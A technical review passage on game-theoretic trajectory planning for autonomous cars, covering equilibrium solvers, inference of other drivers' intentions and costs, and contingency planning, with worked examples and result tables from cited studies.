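The KKT conditions are first-order conditions, so a plan that satisfies them may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the two cars at the crossing would arrive together, and a smooth penalty for closeness is the same whichever car goes first. Arriving slightly earlier or slightly later would then lower the ego vehicle's cost equally, so the slope of its cost with respect to arrival time is zero when the cars arrive together. The same is true for the other driver. A plan in which both keep their speed therefore satisfies the first-order conditions, even though either driver could do better by speeding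 up or slowing down.

To rule out such cases, a solver also has to check that each player's cost curves upwards in every direction the constraints leave open, with the other players' trajectories held fixed. This second-order condition guarantees a strict local equilibrium, where if one player alone makes a small change to its trajectory, its cost rises.

Zhang and Tsiotras combine each car's curvature and active constraints into one matrix, factor it, and count the positive and negative entries on the resulting diagonal. This is faster than checking every open direction separately, which would take too long. In their merging scenario, a car passes if its diagonal has exactly 120 positive entries, one for each unknown, and one negative entry for each active constraint. If a car fails the check during the search, the solver adds just enough upward curvature to correct the count, which pushes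 the next step away from many of the false solutions. After the search, the solver repeats the check on the final answer without the added curvature.

With a single starting guess, a smaller share of converged solutions passed in games with more cars, though the correction raised the share considerably. When the solver could try up to ten random starting guesses and keep the first solution that passed, the share was 100% for two to seven cars and 98% for eight. This suggests that acceptable solutions usually exist and the difficulty is starting close enough to one. But ten attempts can take ten times as long as one. The check doesn't cover larger changes, such as passing in front of a car instead of behind it, and the correction can fail to repel a false solution when the players affect each other strongly.

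The starting guess matters even when a solver has just solved nearly the same game. Planners for a single vehicle often save time by starting from their previous plan, but Zhang and Tsiotras found that in a crowded race this can trap the solver in plans that squeeze between two cars when the car should go around them. They run two solvers at once, one starting from a guess with no control inputs and the other from a guess that follows the track as if there were no other cars.

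Both solvers were also tested in races between miniature cars. In a four-car race on a tight track, the solver with the second-order check typically computed a 20-step plan in under 130 milliseconds. The other solver averaged 120 milliseconds with six cars. In both races, separate controllers, updating 100 times a second, followed the planned paths while the planner computed the next solution. One planner computed every car's trajectory, so the races didn't test whether independent drivers would behave as it predicted.

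### Games with a single optimisation

In some games, called *potential games*, the planner can find an equilibrium with one optimisation. These games have a single function, the *potential*, that changes by exactly the same amount as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes its trajectory. The minimum of the potential is an equilibrium because a player who could lower its own cost alone would also lower the potential. *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (2026) states this result for open-loop trajectory games.

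A driving game has a potential if each player's cost is the sum of an individual term, which depends only on that player's trajectory, and a shared term for each other player, which is identical in both players' costs. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (2026) gives speed and comfort as examples of individual terms and a collision penalty as an example of a shared term. The potential is the sum of all the individual terms and each pair's shared term, counted once.

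The crossing game meets this condition. Its potential is *d*₁² + *kd*₂² + (2 − *d*₁ − *d*₂)², and with *k* = 1 the minimum is where each driver changes their arrival time by 2/3 of a second. This is the selfish solution, and the drivers don't need to be trying to minimize the potential to reach it. Treating the cars as a team and minimizing the sum of their costs would count the short gap twice, so each car would change its arrival time by 0.8 seconds instead.

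Some games that look asymmetric still meet the symmetry requirement. If the other driver's cost for a short gap is three times the ego vehicle's, dividing all of that driver's costs by three restores the symmetry without changing any decision. Rewarding a car in proportion to its lead over the others is also allowed, because each player treats the others' progress as fixed when choosing its own trajectory. The blocking game violates the requirement because the front car's objective favors the cars being in the same lane and the rear car's favors the opposite, so they have no shared term.

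Zhang and colleagues use this structure to speed up games that are nearly potential games. They split the matrix in each Newton step into a symmetric part, which represents aligned interests, and an antisymmetric part, which represents conflict. The solver factors only the symmetric part, which takes less computation than factoring the whole matrix, and then repeatedly corrects the solution to account for the antisymmetric part. The corrections converge if a measure of the conflict's relative strength is below 1. The result satisfies the first-order conditions of the original game but still needs a second-order check.

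The measure averaged 0.00000004 in the highway merge and 0.0002 in the race, so both were very close to potential games. The solver planned 20 steps for eight miniature race cars in under 200 milliseconds. That is fast, but it does not show how well the method would work for drivers whose goals strongly conflict.

If each car has only a few possible actions, the planner can solve the game without calculus. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries every combination of candidate actions, predicts the resulting motion, and picks the combination with the lowest potential. With five possible accelerations per car, the number of combinations grows from 25 for two cars to 390,625 for eight.

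In *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025) calculate that a standard optimiser's work on continuous trajectories grows with the cube of the number of players, so doubling the players makes the computation take eight times as long. They split the optimisation into pieces that run in parallel. In their tests, iLQGames took far longer than the methods that minimised the potential function.

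A potential does not determine who should go first. In the go-or-yield table, "ego goes, other yields" and "ego yields, other goes" have the same potential, so an optimiser could return either.

### Searching for an equilibrium

All the methods that improve a starting guess can miss a better plan on the other side of an obstacle. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by searching a roadmap of possible motions, built for each car before driving. The roadmap's points are combinations of position, heading, speed and steering angle, and its links are one-second motions that the car can physically make.

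An outer search then extends the joint path of all the cars one second at a time, trying the most promising paths first. For each extension, an inner search takes each car in turn, holds the other cars' paths fixed, and looks for a path with a lower cost for that car. If it finds one, the joint path is not an equilibrium, and the outer search drops it along with every longer path that begins with it. This is safe because costs add up over time, so a car that could improve the first part of its path could make the same improvement in the longer path.

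Engle and colleagues prove that the search finds the best equilibrium on the roadmap according to an objective the user chooses. For example, giving one car more weight at a four-way intersection makes that car go first. However, the inner search checks only alternatives that reach the same final state in the same number of steps, so it would miss cases where a driver could do better by ending up somewhere else, such as further down the road.

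The search is too slow for replanning in most of the cases Engle and colleagues tested. On a laptop with an Intel i9-14900HX processor, planning for two cars on a two-lane road took between 0.03 and 4.6 seconds, depending on the distance to the goal. Planning for three cars on that road took 10.7 seconds even for the nearest goal, and the slowest three-car case, on a racetrack, took 526 seconds. These times exclude building the roadmaps. The researchers compute a plan once and then carry it out, and they say the computing demands currently rule out real-time feedback.

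### Learning the other driver's response

*A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) replaces part of the game with a neural network trained in advance to predict how the other player responds to the ego vehicle's trajectory. During driving, the planner solves the ego vehicle's KKT conditions with the constraint that the other player's trajectory match the network's output. The planner does not need the other player's cost function.

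The game the planner solves depends on how it uses the learned response. Combining the response with the ego vehicle's first-order condition gives the Nash solution, while substituting it into the ego vehicle's cost before minimising makes the ego vehicle a Stackelberg leader. Rabbani and colleagues solve the Nash game. They prove that a perfect response map leads to a local equilibrium, but their proof assumes that the ego vehicle's first-order conditions guarantee a minimum. These conditions alone do not, so the second-order condition is needed here too.

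The network was trained on 27,067 simulated trajectories and tested on 1,200 starting positions in a two-car race, with the cars at most 0.7 metres apart. The two other methods, iterated best response and DG-SQP, had full access to both players' costs. DG-SQP solves the joint conditions through a series of quadratic approximations.

| Method | Games solved | Median time | 95th percentile | Plans with cars too close |
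|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 88.4% | 0.24 s | 0.84 s | 8.4% |
| DG-SQP | 62.0% | 0.70 s | 7.34 s | 0.8% |
| Learned best-response map | 70.0% | 0.84 s | 2.20 s | 7.1% |

The learned map needs less information but was not faster. Most of its failures occurred because the solver could find no plan that satisfied both the constraints and the network. Iterated best response solved the most games, usually in only two rounds, but about one in twelve of its plans broke the safety distance, so a solver can report success on an unsafe plan.

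### Comparing the times

*Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues, 2025) compares three planners at an intersection where the ego vehicle turns left, another car goes straight and a pedestrian crosses. The scenario lasts about five seconds. Over ten runs, total computation time averaged 178 seconds for a planner based on iLQGames, 46 seconds for an optimisation-based planner and 1 second for the paper's own search-based planner. The paper does not state the hardware used.

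The fastest planner solves a much smaller problem by looking only one step ahead and giving each road user a few possible directions. It checks every combination of directions for an equilibrium. A separate rule then adjusts the ego vehicle's speed, while the planner treats everyone else's speed as constant. There may be no equilibrium among the combinations, and Panahandeh and colleagues leave that case for future work. The planner ran on a real shuttle bus, which steered around a parked car that was pulling out on a rainy day.

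The 46-second planner uses a form of iterated best response, alternating between the road users' optimisation problems and blending each new answer with earlier ones. Rabbani and colleagues' version of the same basic method took a median of 0.24 seconds, but they timed single plans, not a whole scenario, and their game had two players instead of three and looked only half a second ahead. The iLQGames approach may not always be as slow as its 178-second result either, since Zhang and colleagues cite real-time uses of the same family of methods in drone racing and traffic.

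| Planner | Road users | Planning period | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Tsiotras, second-order check | 4 miniature cars | 20 steps | not stated for the race | typically under 0.13 s per plan |
| Zhang and Tsiotras, two starting guesses | 6 miniature cars | not stated for the race | not stated for the race | 0.12 s per plan on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 miniature cars | 20 steps | not stated for the race | under 0.2 s per plan |
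| Rabbani and colleagues, three methods | 2 simulated cars | 10 steps, 0.5 s | Intel i9-13900HX, one thread | medians of 0.24 to 0.84 s per plan |
| Engle and colleagues | 3 simulated cars | one-second steps to the goal | Intel i9-14900HX laptop | up to 526 s per plan |
| Panahandeh and colleagues, own planner | 3 simulated road users | one step | not stated | 1 s per scenario |

How far ahead a planner looks depends on the length of each step as well as the number of steps. Twenty steps cover two seconds if each lasts 0.1 seconds, but only one second if each lasts 0.05 seconds. Crowding also affects solve time. Zhang and colleagues' solver was faster in the physical race than in their simulations, where they deliberately started the cars close together.

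On the road, slow solution times matter more than typical ones. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 7 metres during DG-SQP's median solution time but 73 metres during its 95th-percentile time. Until the new plan is ready, the car has to keep following the old one or do something simpler, such as braking.

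## How does a car infer what other road users want?

Most of these solvers need a cost function for every player, but the ego vehicle has only its own. It has to estimate the other players' cost functions from their motion. This problem is called an *inverse game*, and solving it means finding the cost parameters that would make the observed motion an equilibrium.

In the soft-gap crossing, the unknown parameter *k* measures how much the other driver minds speeding up. If the ego vehicle delays by *d*₁ seconds, the other driver's best response is to advance by *d*₂ = (2 − *d*₁)/(*k* + 1), so *k* = (2 − *d*₁)/*d*₂ − 1. For a delay of 0.857 seconds and an advance of 0.286, *k* is 3. But an error of 0.1 seconds in measuring the advance changes the estimate substantially. A measured advance of 0.386 seconds gives a *k* of 1.96, and 0.186 seconds gives 5.15.

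### Fitting costs to noisy observations

A simple way to solve an inverse game is to put the measured trajectories into each player's first-order conditions and choose the costs that come closest to satisfying them. This method treats the measurements as exact and needs every player's full state and controls. If the sensors miss some of these, the vehicle has to reconstruct them first without using the game model.

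Peters estimates the costs and trajectories together by finding the combination that makes the measurements most probable. The trajectories must satisfy the first-order conditions of the game with those costs. With Gaussian sensor noise, this means minimizing the squared distance between the measured and estimated trajectories.

At the crossing, the ego vehicle's delay must also be a best response. No value of *k* makes a delay of 0.857 seconds and an advance of 0.386 seconds an equilibrium, so at least one measurement must be off. If both are equally noisy, the closest equilibrium has an advance of 0.366 seconds and gives *k* = 2.23, which is closer to the true value of 3 than the earlier estimate of 1.96. When the measured advance is 0.186 seconds, the estimate improves from 5.15 to 4.36.

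The weights in a driver's cost function also need to be restricted. If they were all zero, every trajectory would have the same cost and any motion would be an equilibrium. One remedy is to keep each weight above a minimum and make the weights add up to one.

Peters compared the two approaches on 880 noisy recordings of a simulated game in which two vehicles cross paths on the way to their goals. In 104 cases, the simple approach produced cost functions that were too ill-conditioned to use for computing trajectories. This rose to 218 cases when the sensors did not measure speed. The joint method had no such failures, and noise affected its estimates less.

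A moving car has to predict the rest of an interaction from its beginning, and the joint method was also better at this. It predicted the next ten steps more accurately after observing five steps than the simple approach did after observing fifteen. In one run, a vehicle turned left early to make room for another that it would meet later. Because the joint method includes future steps in the game, the turn fit a modest preference for keeping away from other vehicles. The simple approach treats the game as ending with the last observation, so it could attribute the turn only to an extreme preference for distance, and it wrongly predicted that the two vehicles would hurry apart.

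### Estimating costs while driving

The joint method had only been tested on inference, and it did not handle limits such as a minimum distance between cars. Peters therefore developed an online version that treats the game solver as a function from costs to trajectories and calculates how the trajectories change when the costs change slightly.

For the crossing, this function gives the other car's equilibrium advance as 1/(*k* + 0.5). At *k* = 1 the advance is 0.67 seconds, and it shrinks at a rate of 0.44 seconds per unit of *k*. If the other car is on course to advance by only 0.29 seconds, the planner should raise *k*. A full driving game has no such formula, but the equations that hold at the equilibrium must also hold at the new equilibrium after a small change in the costs. This gives a linear system for the rate of change, which takes little computation to solve once the solver has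 found the original equilibrium.

At every planning step, the vehicle improves its cost estimate with up to 30 small corrections, solves the game with the new estimate, and applies the first control. Peters tested this on a simulated on-ramp, with 100 trials for each number of cars. In the seven-car merge, the online version had one collision, against seven for the earlier method and 43 for a planner that assumed constant velocities. The advantage over the earlier method is plausible but not firmly established (two-sided exact test, p of about 0.065). With three and five cars, the two methods differed by at most one collision.

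Each plan took an average of 0.08 seconds to compute with three cars and 0.68 seconds with seven. Starting from a neural network's guess cut the seven-car time to 0.27 seconds, and there were three collisions.

In the hardware test, a small wheeled robot called a Jackal followed another Jackal, and then a person, without knowing where either was going. It inferred the goal and avoided collisions, taking an average of 0.035 seconds per plan on a laptop-class processor. This shows that the method can run on a moving robot, but the test had only one other player at a time and a speed limit of 0.8 metres per second.

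### Updating a belief over a few hypotheses

Often the vehicle only needs to distinguish among a few things a driver might intend to do. It can then assign a probability to each intent, solve the game under each one to predict where the other car will be next, and use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities from the car's observed position.

Suppose the car ahead may stay in its lane or merge into the ego vehicle's, and each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. The game predicts that at the next step the car will be 0 metres from its lane centre if it is staying, and 0.4 metres towards the ego vehicle's lane if it is merging. Actual positions scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the ego vehicle observes the car at 0.1 metres.

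For a Gaussian, the likelihood of an observation is proportional to exp(−error²/2*σ*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation:

- Under "stay", the error is 0.1 metres and the likelihood is proportional to exp(−0.125).
- Under "merge", the error is 0.3 metres and the likelihood is proportional to exp(−1.125).

The ratio is *e*, about 2.72. Since the prior probabilities are equal, the probability of "stay" becomes 2.72/(2.72 + 1), or 0.73. A second observation that favours "stay" equally strongly raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.95. An observation at 0.2 metres, halfway between the predictions, would not change this probability. The vehicle also learns little early in a manoeuvre, because both hypotheses predict almost the same motion.

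Peters uses the standard deviation to represent both sensor error and how closely a person follows the computed plan. If it were 0.4 metres instead of 0.2, the same observation would raise the probability of "stay" only to 0.56. If it is too low, the planner treats an ordinary wobble within the lane as strong evidence.

This update also assumes that the intention does not change. Once the probability of "stay" has reached 0.99, the vehicle needs five observations that each favour "merge" by a factor of *e* before "merge" becomes more probable. A driver who changes lanes on impulse may have completed the lane change by then.

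### A single estimate or a distribution

A short list works for lane choices but not for quantities such as desired speed, which vary continuously. Peters's cost-fitting methods can estimate these quantities, but they return a single best estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. LUCIDGames, which Simon Le Cleac'h, Mac Schwager and Zachary Manchester published in 2021, was an early attempt to keep a probability distribution over the possible values. It uses an unscented Kalman filter, which solves the game at a few carefully chosen parameter values rather than at a large random sample.

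*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu et al., 2026) points out that LUCIDGames can represent only beliefs with one peak. If a driver may be heading for either of two exits, such a belief can cover only one exit, or centre on the space between the two, where the driver is unlikely to be going.

Jain and colleagues train a neural network to produce the distribution, extending a method from *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (2024). During training, one part of the network turns an observed interaction into a distribution over a short code, and another part turns samples of the code into cost parameters. A game solver computes the trajectories that those costs would produce, and training adjusts the network until these trajectories match the observed ones. Training doesn't require recordings labeled with the drivers' true goals. On the road, the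 network draws 1,000 samples of the other driver's costs in about 7 milliseconds without solving a game.

The main test was a simulated intersection where an oncoming car either turned left across the ego vehicle's path or went straight. The table gives collision rates for runs in which the oncoming car turned left. Jain and colleagues counted a collision whenever the cars came closer together than they ever did in runs where the ego vehicle knew the other car's goal.

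| How the ego vehicle chose the other car's goal | Other car arrived first | Ego vehicle arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for the whole learned distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable goal in the learned distribution | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Single best fit to the observed motion | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Random goal from the learned prior, ignoring the motion | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Using the single best-fitting goal for the other car worked hardly better than ignoring that car's motion. Before the other car reached the intersection, many goals explained its approach equally well, so the fitting method returned a more or less arbitrary one. That goal was often "straight", and the ego vehicle committed to crossing.

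The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 runs, which would mean one collision for the most probable goal and 22 for the best fit. The second row shows that most of the improvement does not require planning for several goals at once, which is the subject of the next section. The network's knowledge of which goals were common helped most. The training and test drivers came from the same simulated population, so the network's prior was about as good as a prior can be. On a real road, the prior would have to match the drivers there.

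The network can also use a camera image, which helps most when a car has just appeared and has no observed motion. Jain and colleagues made blue cars always turn left and red cars always go straight, to stand in for turn signals. When the other car turned left and arrived first, the collision rate fell from 1.57% without images to zero with them. In a second test, the image showed only whether the vehicle was a truck, which could not turn left because of a height limit. When the ego vehicle saw a truck, it drove on without steering unnecessarily. These tests had few collisions, and real turn signals are less reliable than the colour code.

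### Correct costs, different equilibria

Knowing everyone's costs is not enough to prevent a crash. In the go-or-yield merge, two drivers who know every cost in the table still crash if each follows the equilibrium in which that driver goes first.

The vehicle therefore has to infer which equilibrium the other driver expects. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a robot infer which equilibrium the people around it are aiming for and play its own part in it. In the paper's simulations of a robot moving among people, inferring the equilibrium made the robot's predictions more accurate, and aligning with it improved every player's objective value.

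The car can use Bayes' rule here as it does for intentions, with one hypothesis for each equilibrium. In the merge, "other yields" predicts that the car behind will slow down, and "other goes" predicts that it will hold its speed. Going is the better choice for the ego vehicle only if the probability that the other driver goes is below 4/102, or about 3.9%. Starting from even odds, the ego vehicle would need four observations that each favour "other yields" by a factor of *e* to get below that threshold, because three would leave the probability at 4.7%.

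Alignment is easiest when only one side adapts. If both cars run the same procedure, each may see the other starting to go, conclude that the other expects to go first, and yield. Each then sees the other yielding and starts to go again, like two people trying to pass in a corridor. A rule that both follow, such as right of way, breaks the symmetry.

### Letting vehicles announce their intentions

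Vehicles could broadcast their objectives instead of inferring each other's. But a message may be wrong because of a fault, an attack or a driver who signals and then does something else. In *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues (2023) treat the message as one hypothesis alongside a stored list of alternatives. The vehicle solves the game under each hypothesis, compares the results with the observed motion, and plans with the most probable hypothesis.

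Unlike the update worked through above, theirs gives each hypothesis a weight inversely proportional to its mismatch with the observed motion, then blends the new weights with the old ones at a fixed rate. If the mismatches are 0.1 for "stay" and 0.3 for "merge", the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With a blending rate of 0.6, the belief in "stay" moves from 0.5 to 0.65. Repeating the observation moves it towards 0.75 but never beyond, whereas Bayes' rule would approach certainty. However, the blended belief recovers quickly if a driver changes their mind. From 0.75, a single observation with the mismatches reversed puts "merge" ahead.

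In one overtaking simulation, the slower car sent a message that it would move right but stayed in the left lane. A planner that relied on the message repeatedly bumped into the slower car and eventually pushed it aside. The adaptive planner detected the mismatch and overtook on the right.

Chahine and colleagues then ran a three-car merge 100 times with a false message and 100 times with a true one. They called a run risky if two cars came within 30% of the collision distance.

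| Hypotheses the planner could use | False message: risky | False message: crashed | True message: risky | True message: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two stored alternatives only | 2% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Message and both alternatives | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Using both sources worked best, but the false-message test was favourable because the stored list included the driver's true cost function. In a harder overtaking test, none of the three stored alternatives was exact, and the cars avoided a collision only when the blending rate was 0.8 or higher.

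Computing time grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses. With four cars, it rose from 0.78 seconds for one hypothesis to 2.27 seconds for three. Human drivers also cannot transmit a cost function, so turn signals and brake lights are the closest equivalent in mixed traffic. Even when messages are truthful, it remains unclear which equilibrium each driver expects.

### What motion cannot reveal

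A preference that does not affect a driver's motion cannot be inferred from it. Jain and colleagues simulated two cars on a single-lane road where the rear car could not pass. When the rear driver wanted to go faster than the front car, every such desired speed produced much the same motion, because the rear car could only follow. The learned distribution correctly stayed broad and close to the prior. When the rear driver preferred to go slower than the front car, the distribution narrowed around the true value. A method that returns only a best fit would give a single value in both cases, without indicating how uncertain it was.

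The compulsory two-second gap at the crossing similarly prevents a car from inferring *k*. Every split of the adjustment between the two cars is an equilibrium whatever *k* is, so seeing the ego vehicle delay by 1.5 seconds and the other car advance by 0.5 gives no information about the other driver's reluctance. A solver that uses the same multiplier for both players, as Peters's online version does, would still return an estimate of 3 for *k*, but only because of its convention for sharing the adjustment.

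Conversely, almost identical costs can lead to very different motion. Chahine and colleagues give the example of a car that merges behind another if its desired speed is below a threshold, and in front if it is above. Near that threshold, a tiny error in the estimate of the desired speed reverses the prediction. They expect such cases to be rare.

More seriously, the list may not include the driver's true intention, as in both crashes in the merge table. The merging car ignored a truthful message that the other driver would make way, and neither of its stored alternatives described that driver.

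The vehicle can't tell from the belief alone that all its hypotheses are wrong, because their probabilities always add up to one. Suppose the car ahead swerves 0.6 metres away from the ego vehicle's lane, perhaps to avoid something on the road. This is three standard deviations from the "stay" prediction and five from "merge". Bayes' rule raises the probability of "stay" from 0.5 to 0.9997, even though neither hypothesis describes what the driver is doing. The vehicle could detect this by checking whether the observed position is plausible under the best hypothesis, or by adding a "none of these" hypothesis with a wide spread of predicted positions. Peters names the fixed list of hypotheses as a limitation and suggests finding hypotheses automatically.

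The driving simulations could not show how often this would happen in traffic, because the simulated drivers' motion came from solving the same kind of game that the planners assumed. Some real drivers may not be minimising any cost function of that form, and then even a long list of hypotheses would not include the right one.

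## How does a car plan for several possible intentions at once?

A car often has to act before it knows which of its intent hypotheses is right, even when its list includes the right one. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 20 metres from a crossing where a pedestrian may step out. In 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian's movement will show whether they are going to cross. The car can brake at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²) at most.

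If the car assumes that the pedestrian will stay put, it holds its speed for 1.5 seconds and then has 5 metres left. Stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of 10 m/s², which is more than its brakes can produce. *Certainty-equivalent planning* like this treats the most probable hypothesis as if it were known to be true.

Alternatively, the car can make one plan that is safe in both cases. It then has to stop before the crossing whatever the pedestrian does, so it brakes at 2.5 m/s² from the start. This is *fixed-uncertainty planning*, which assumes the car will learn nothing more before the plan ends.

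The car can also brake at only 1 m/s² until the pedestrian's intention is clear. After 1.5 seconds it is travelling at 8.5 m/s with 6.1 metres left, and it can still stop in that distance by braking at 5.9 m/s². If the pedestrian stays put, the car speeds up again from 8.5 m/s, whereas a car following the single cautious plan would have slowed to 6.25 m/s by then.

The gentle braking is the *trunk* of a *contingency plan*, and the two continuations, stopping and driving on, are its *branches*. The *branching time* is the moment when the plan assumes the car will know the pedestrian's intention. Until then, the steering, braking and acceleration must be identical under every hypothesis. Without this rule, an optimiser would hold speed in one branch and brake from the start in the other, and the car would have to choose between them immediately. A plan that obeys the rule is *non-anticipative*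 because it never uses information the car does not have yet.

The later the car will know, the more it has to brake in advance:

| When the car learns the intention | Gentlest safe braking until then |
|---|---|
| Within 1.17 s | none |
| After 1.5 s | 0.97 m/s² |
| After 2 s | 1.76 m/s² |
| After 3 s | 2.38 m/s² |
| Not before the crossing | 2.5 m/s² |

A car that still can't tell which intention is correct after 1.5 seconds has to take the stopping branch. If it kept braking at 1 m/s² for another 0.2 seconds, it would then need to brake at 7.75 m/s² to stop in time. Even at full braking, it would still be moving at about 4 m/s when it reached the crossing.

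An emergency manoeuvre is therefore useful only if the trunk keeps it possible. In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish reactive methods, which respond once the car has detected or reliably inferred an event, from proactive methods, which keep several responses open beforehand. They find that engineers mostly handle faults inside the car reactively, while uncertainty about other road users increasingly calls for branching plans.

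### From planetary rovers to car doors

Early contingency planners chose routes. Alsterda and Gerdes (2021), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, describe one that allowed for possible blockages at bottlenecks and another, from NASA, that prepared a planetary rover for a low battery or a failed instrument. Hardy and Campbell (2013), in *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, applied the idea to cars driving close to others whose intentions are unknown. Their planner computes several paths that share a first segment, so the car is ready if, for example, an oncoming vehicle turns in front of it.

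The next step was to build contingencies into the controller that steers the car. Control engineers use the term *model predictive control* (MPC) for receding-horizon planning in which the optimiser computes the control commands as well as the path. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) describes a controller that computes a normal plan and an emergency plan together, both starting with the same steering command. The car carries out that command and the controller recomputes both plans, so it never has to choose between them.

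In a test of this approach, an automated Volkswagen GTI took a left turn at 5 metres per second on a snowy road that might also be icy. An ordinary controller followed the centre of the lane onto polished ice and slid past the edge of the road. The contingency controller approached wide and turned in early, and ran only 20 centimetres over the edge. Computing both plans took an average of 11 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 milliseconds for a single plan.

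In the 2021 test, a two-ton research car drove past a row of parked cars at 12 metres per second. One car had just parked, so its door might open a metre into the lane. The research car moved about 11 centimetres away from the centre of its lane while the door was still closed, then steered around the door when it opened. The controller could only steer, although Alsterda and Gerdes note that slowing down may be the best response in practice. They gave the controller the hazard's position and the door's maximum opening speed in advance, so the test did not show whether a car could recognise the danger itself. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) applies contingency planning to road users hidden from view.

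### How much each branch should count

A planner usually weights the cost of each branch by its probability. Alsterda and Gerdes work through a simple case, in which a point moves towards a barrier ten steps away and may need to be one unit higher when it gets there. The cost of each upward move is the square of its size. A single plan that is safe either way rises by 0.1 units at every step.

If the planner finds out after one step which branch applies, the first move in the contingency plan is *P*/(*P* + 9), where *P* is the weight on the emergency branch. If *P* is 0.25, the first move is 0.027 units and each of the nine later moves in the emergency branch is 0.108. The later moves are four times as large because there is only a one-in-four chance that they will be needed. The point does not rise in advance if *P* is 0, and it follows the single cautious plan if *P* is 1.

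The emergency branch has to clear the barrier whatever the value of *P*, so a poor choice makes the motion less efficient but still leaves an escape route. Choosing *P* well is hard because the best value may not match the probability that the barrier rises. In one set of simulations, the barrier had a 10% chance of starting to rise at each step, or about 65% over ten steps, but a weight of about 25% gave the lowest average cost. This was partly because the plan assumed that the barrier's behavior would be known after one step, whereas the barrier could start rising at any step.

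*Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) allows a plan to branch more than once. The planner builds a tree of what another vehicle might do, such as holding its speed, slowing down or changing lanes, and gives the ego vehicle a tree of trajectories with the same shape. With two possible behaviours and two successive branching points, the tree has one trunk, then two branches, then four. The probability of each branch depends on where the ego vehicle plans to be, so the planner can account for the possibility that moving over may make the other car more likely to slow down.

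*An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (2024) points out that these probabilities may be wrong. One precaution, which Chen and colleagues also use, is to minimise the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an outcome with a cost of 100, and otherwise the cost is zero. The ordinary average is 10. Among the worst 20% of outcomes, half have a cost of 100, so their average is 50. The ordinary average would also be 50 if the bad outcome had a 50% chance instead of 10%. In general, averaging over the worst fifth protects against probabilities that are up to five times too low.

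The planner in *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) limits risk directly. It generates many candidate trunks and branches, and rejects any whose risk exceeds 0.05 at any moment. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, which depends on the vehicles' masses and relative speed. The planner checks each trunk against all the intentions, and each branch only against the intention it is planned for. It then picks the remaining plan with the lowest cost, weighting each branch by its belief in that branch's intention, which it updates from the other cars' motion.

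In 100 simulated runs at a T-junction with two other cars, RACP was faster than the cautious planners and safer than the planner that bet on the most probable intentions:

| Planner | Distance covered | Closest approach | Reported collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACP | 91.3 m | 1.58 m | 0% |
| RACP without the belief update | 85.6 m | 1.94 m | 0% |
| One plan for all intentions | 83.2 m | 2.08 m | 0% |
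| Most probable intentions only | 96.6 m | 1.06 m | 3.94% |

Distances are averages. The collision rate in the last row does not correspond to a whole number of runs out of 100, so it is unclear exactly what it measures. RACP was faster than the single cautious plan, but it decided later, stopped closer to the other cars and braked harder.

In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, RACP took an average of 3.84 seconds, compared with 4.68 for Chen and colleagues' planner. RACP's belief update is a more likely explanation for most of the difference than Mustafa and colleagues' suggestion that the older planner overreacts to improbable branches. RACP took 4.46 seconds without the update, and both planners weight branches by probability.

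### Giving each version of the other driver a part in the game

These planners start from a model of how the other road user behaves. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *contingency game*, in which the other road user is a player who responds to the ego vehicle's plan. The planner creates one version of that player for each hypothesis about the player's intent. For a jaywalking pedestrian, one version wants to reach the left side of the road and the other wants to reach the right.

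With two hypotheses, the ego vehicle chooses two trajectories, *z*₁ and *z*₂, to minimise its expected cost:

*b*₁ *J*(*z*₁, *h*₁) + *b*₂ *J*(*z*₂, *h*₂)

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the probabilities of the hypotheses, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the trajectories of the two versions of the pedestrian. If the branching time is step *t*, the first *t* − 1 controls in *z*₁ and *z*₂ must be the same. Each ego trajectory must satisfy the collision limits for its own hypothesis, however unlikely that hypothesis is. Each version of the pedestrian minimises its own cost, taking only the matching ego trajectory as given. A solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium among the ego vehicle and both versions of the pedestrian.

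For example, suppose the ego vehicle in the soft-gap crossing game adds its delay in two parts and incurs a penalty equal to the square of each. It assigns equal probability to the other driver being willing to speed up (*k* = 1) or reluctant (*k* = 3). The other driver chooses a single advance, as before.

| When the plan branches | First delay | Second delay if willing | Second delay if reluctant | Ego's expected cost |
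|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first delay | 0.50 s if willing, 0.60 s if reluctant | 0.50 s | 0.60 s | 0.915 |
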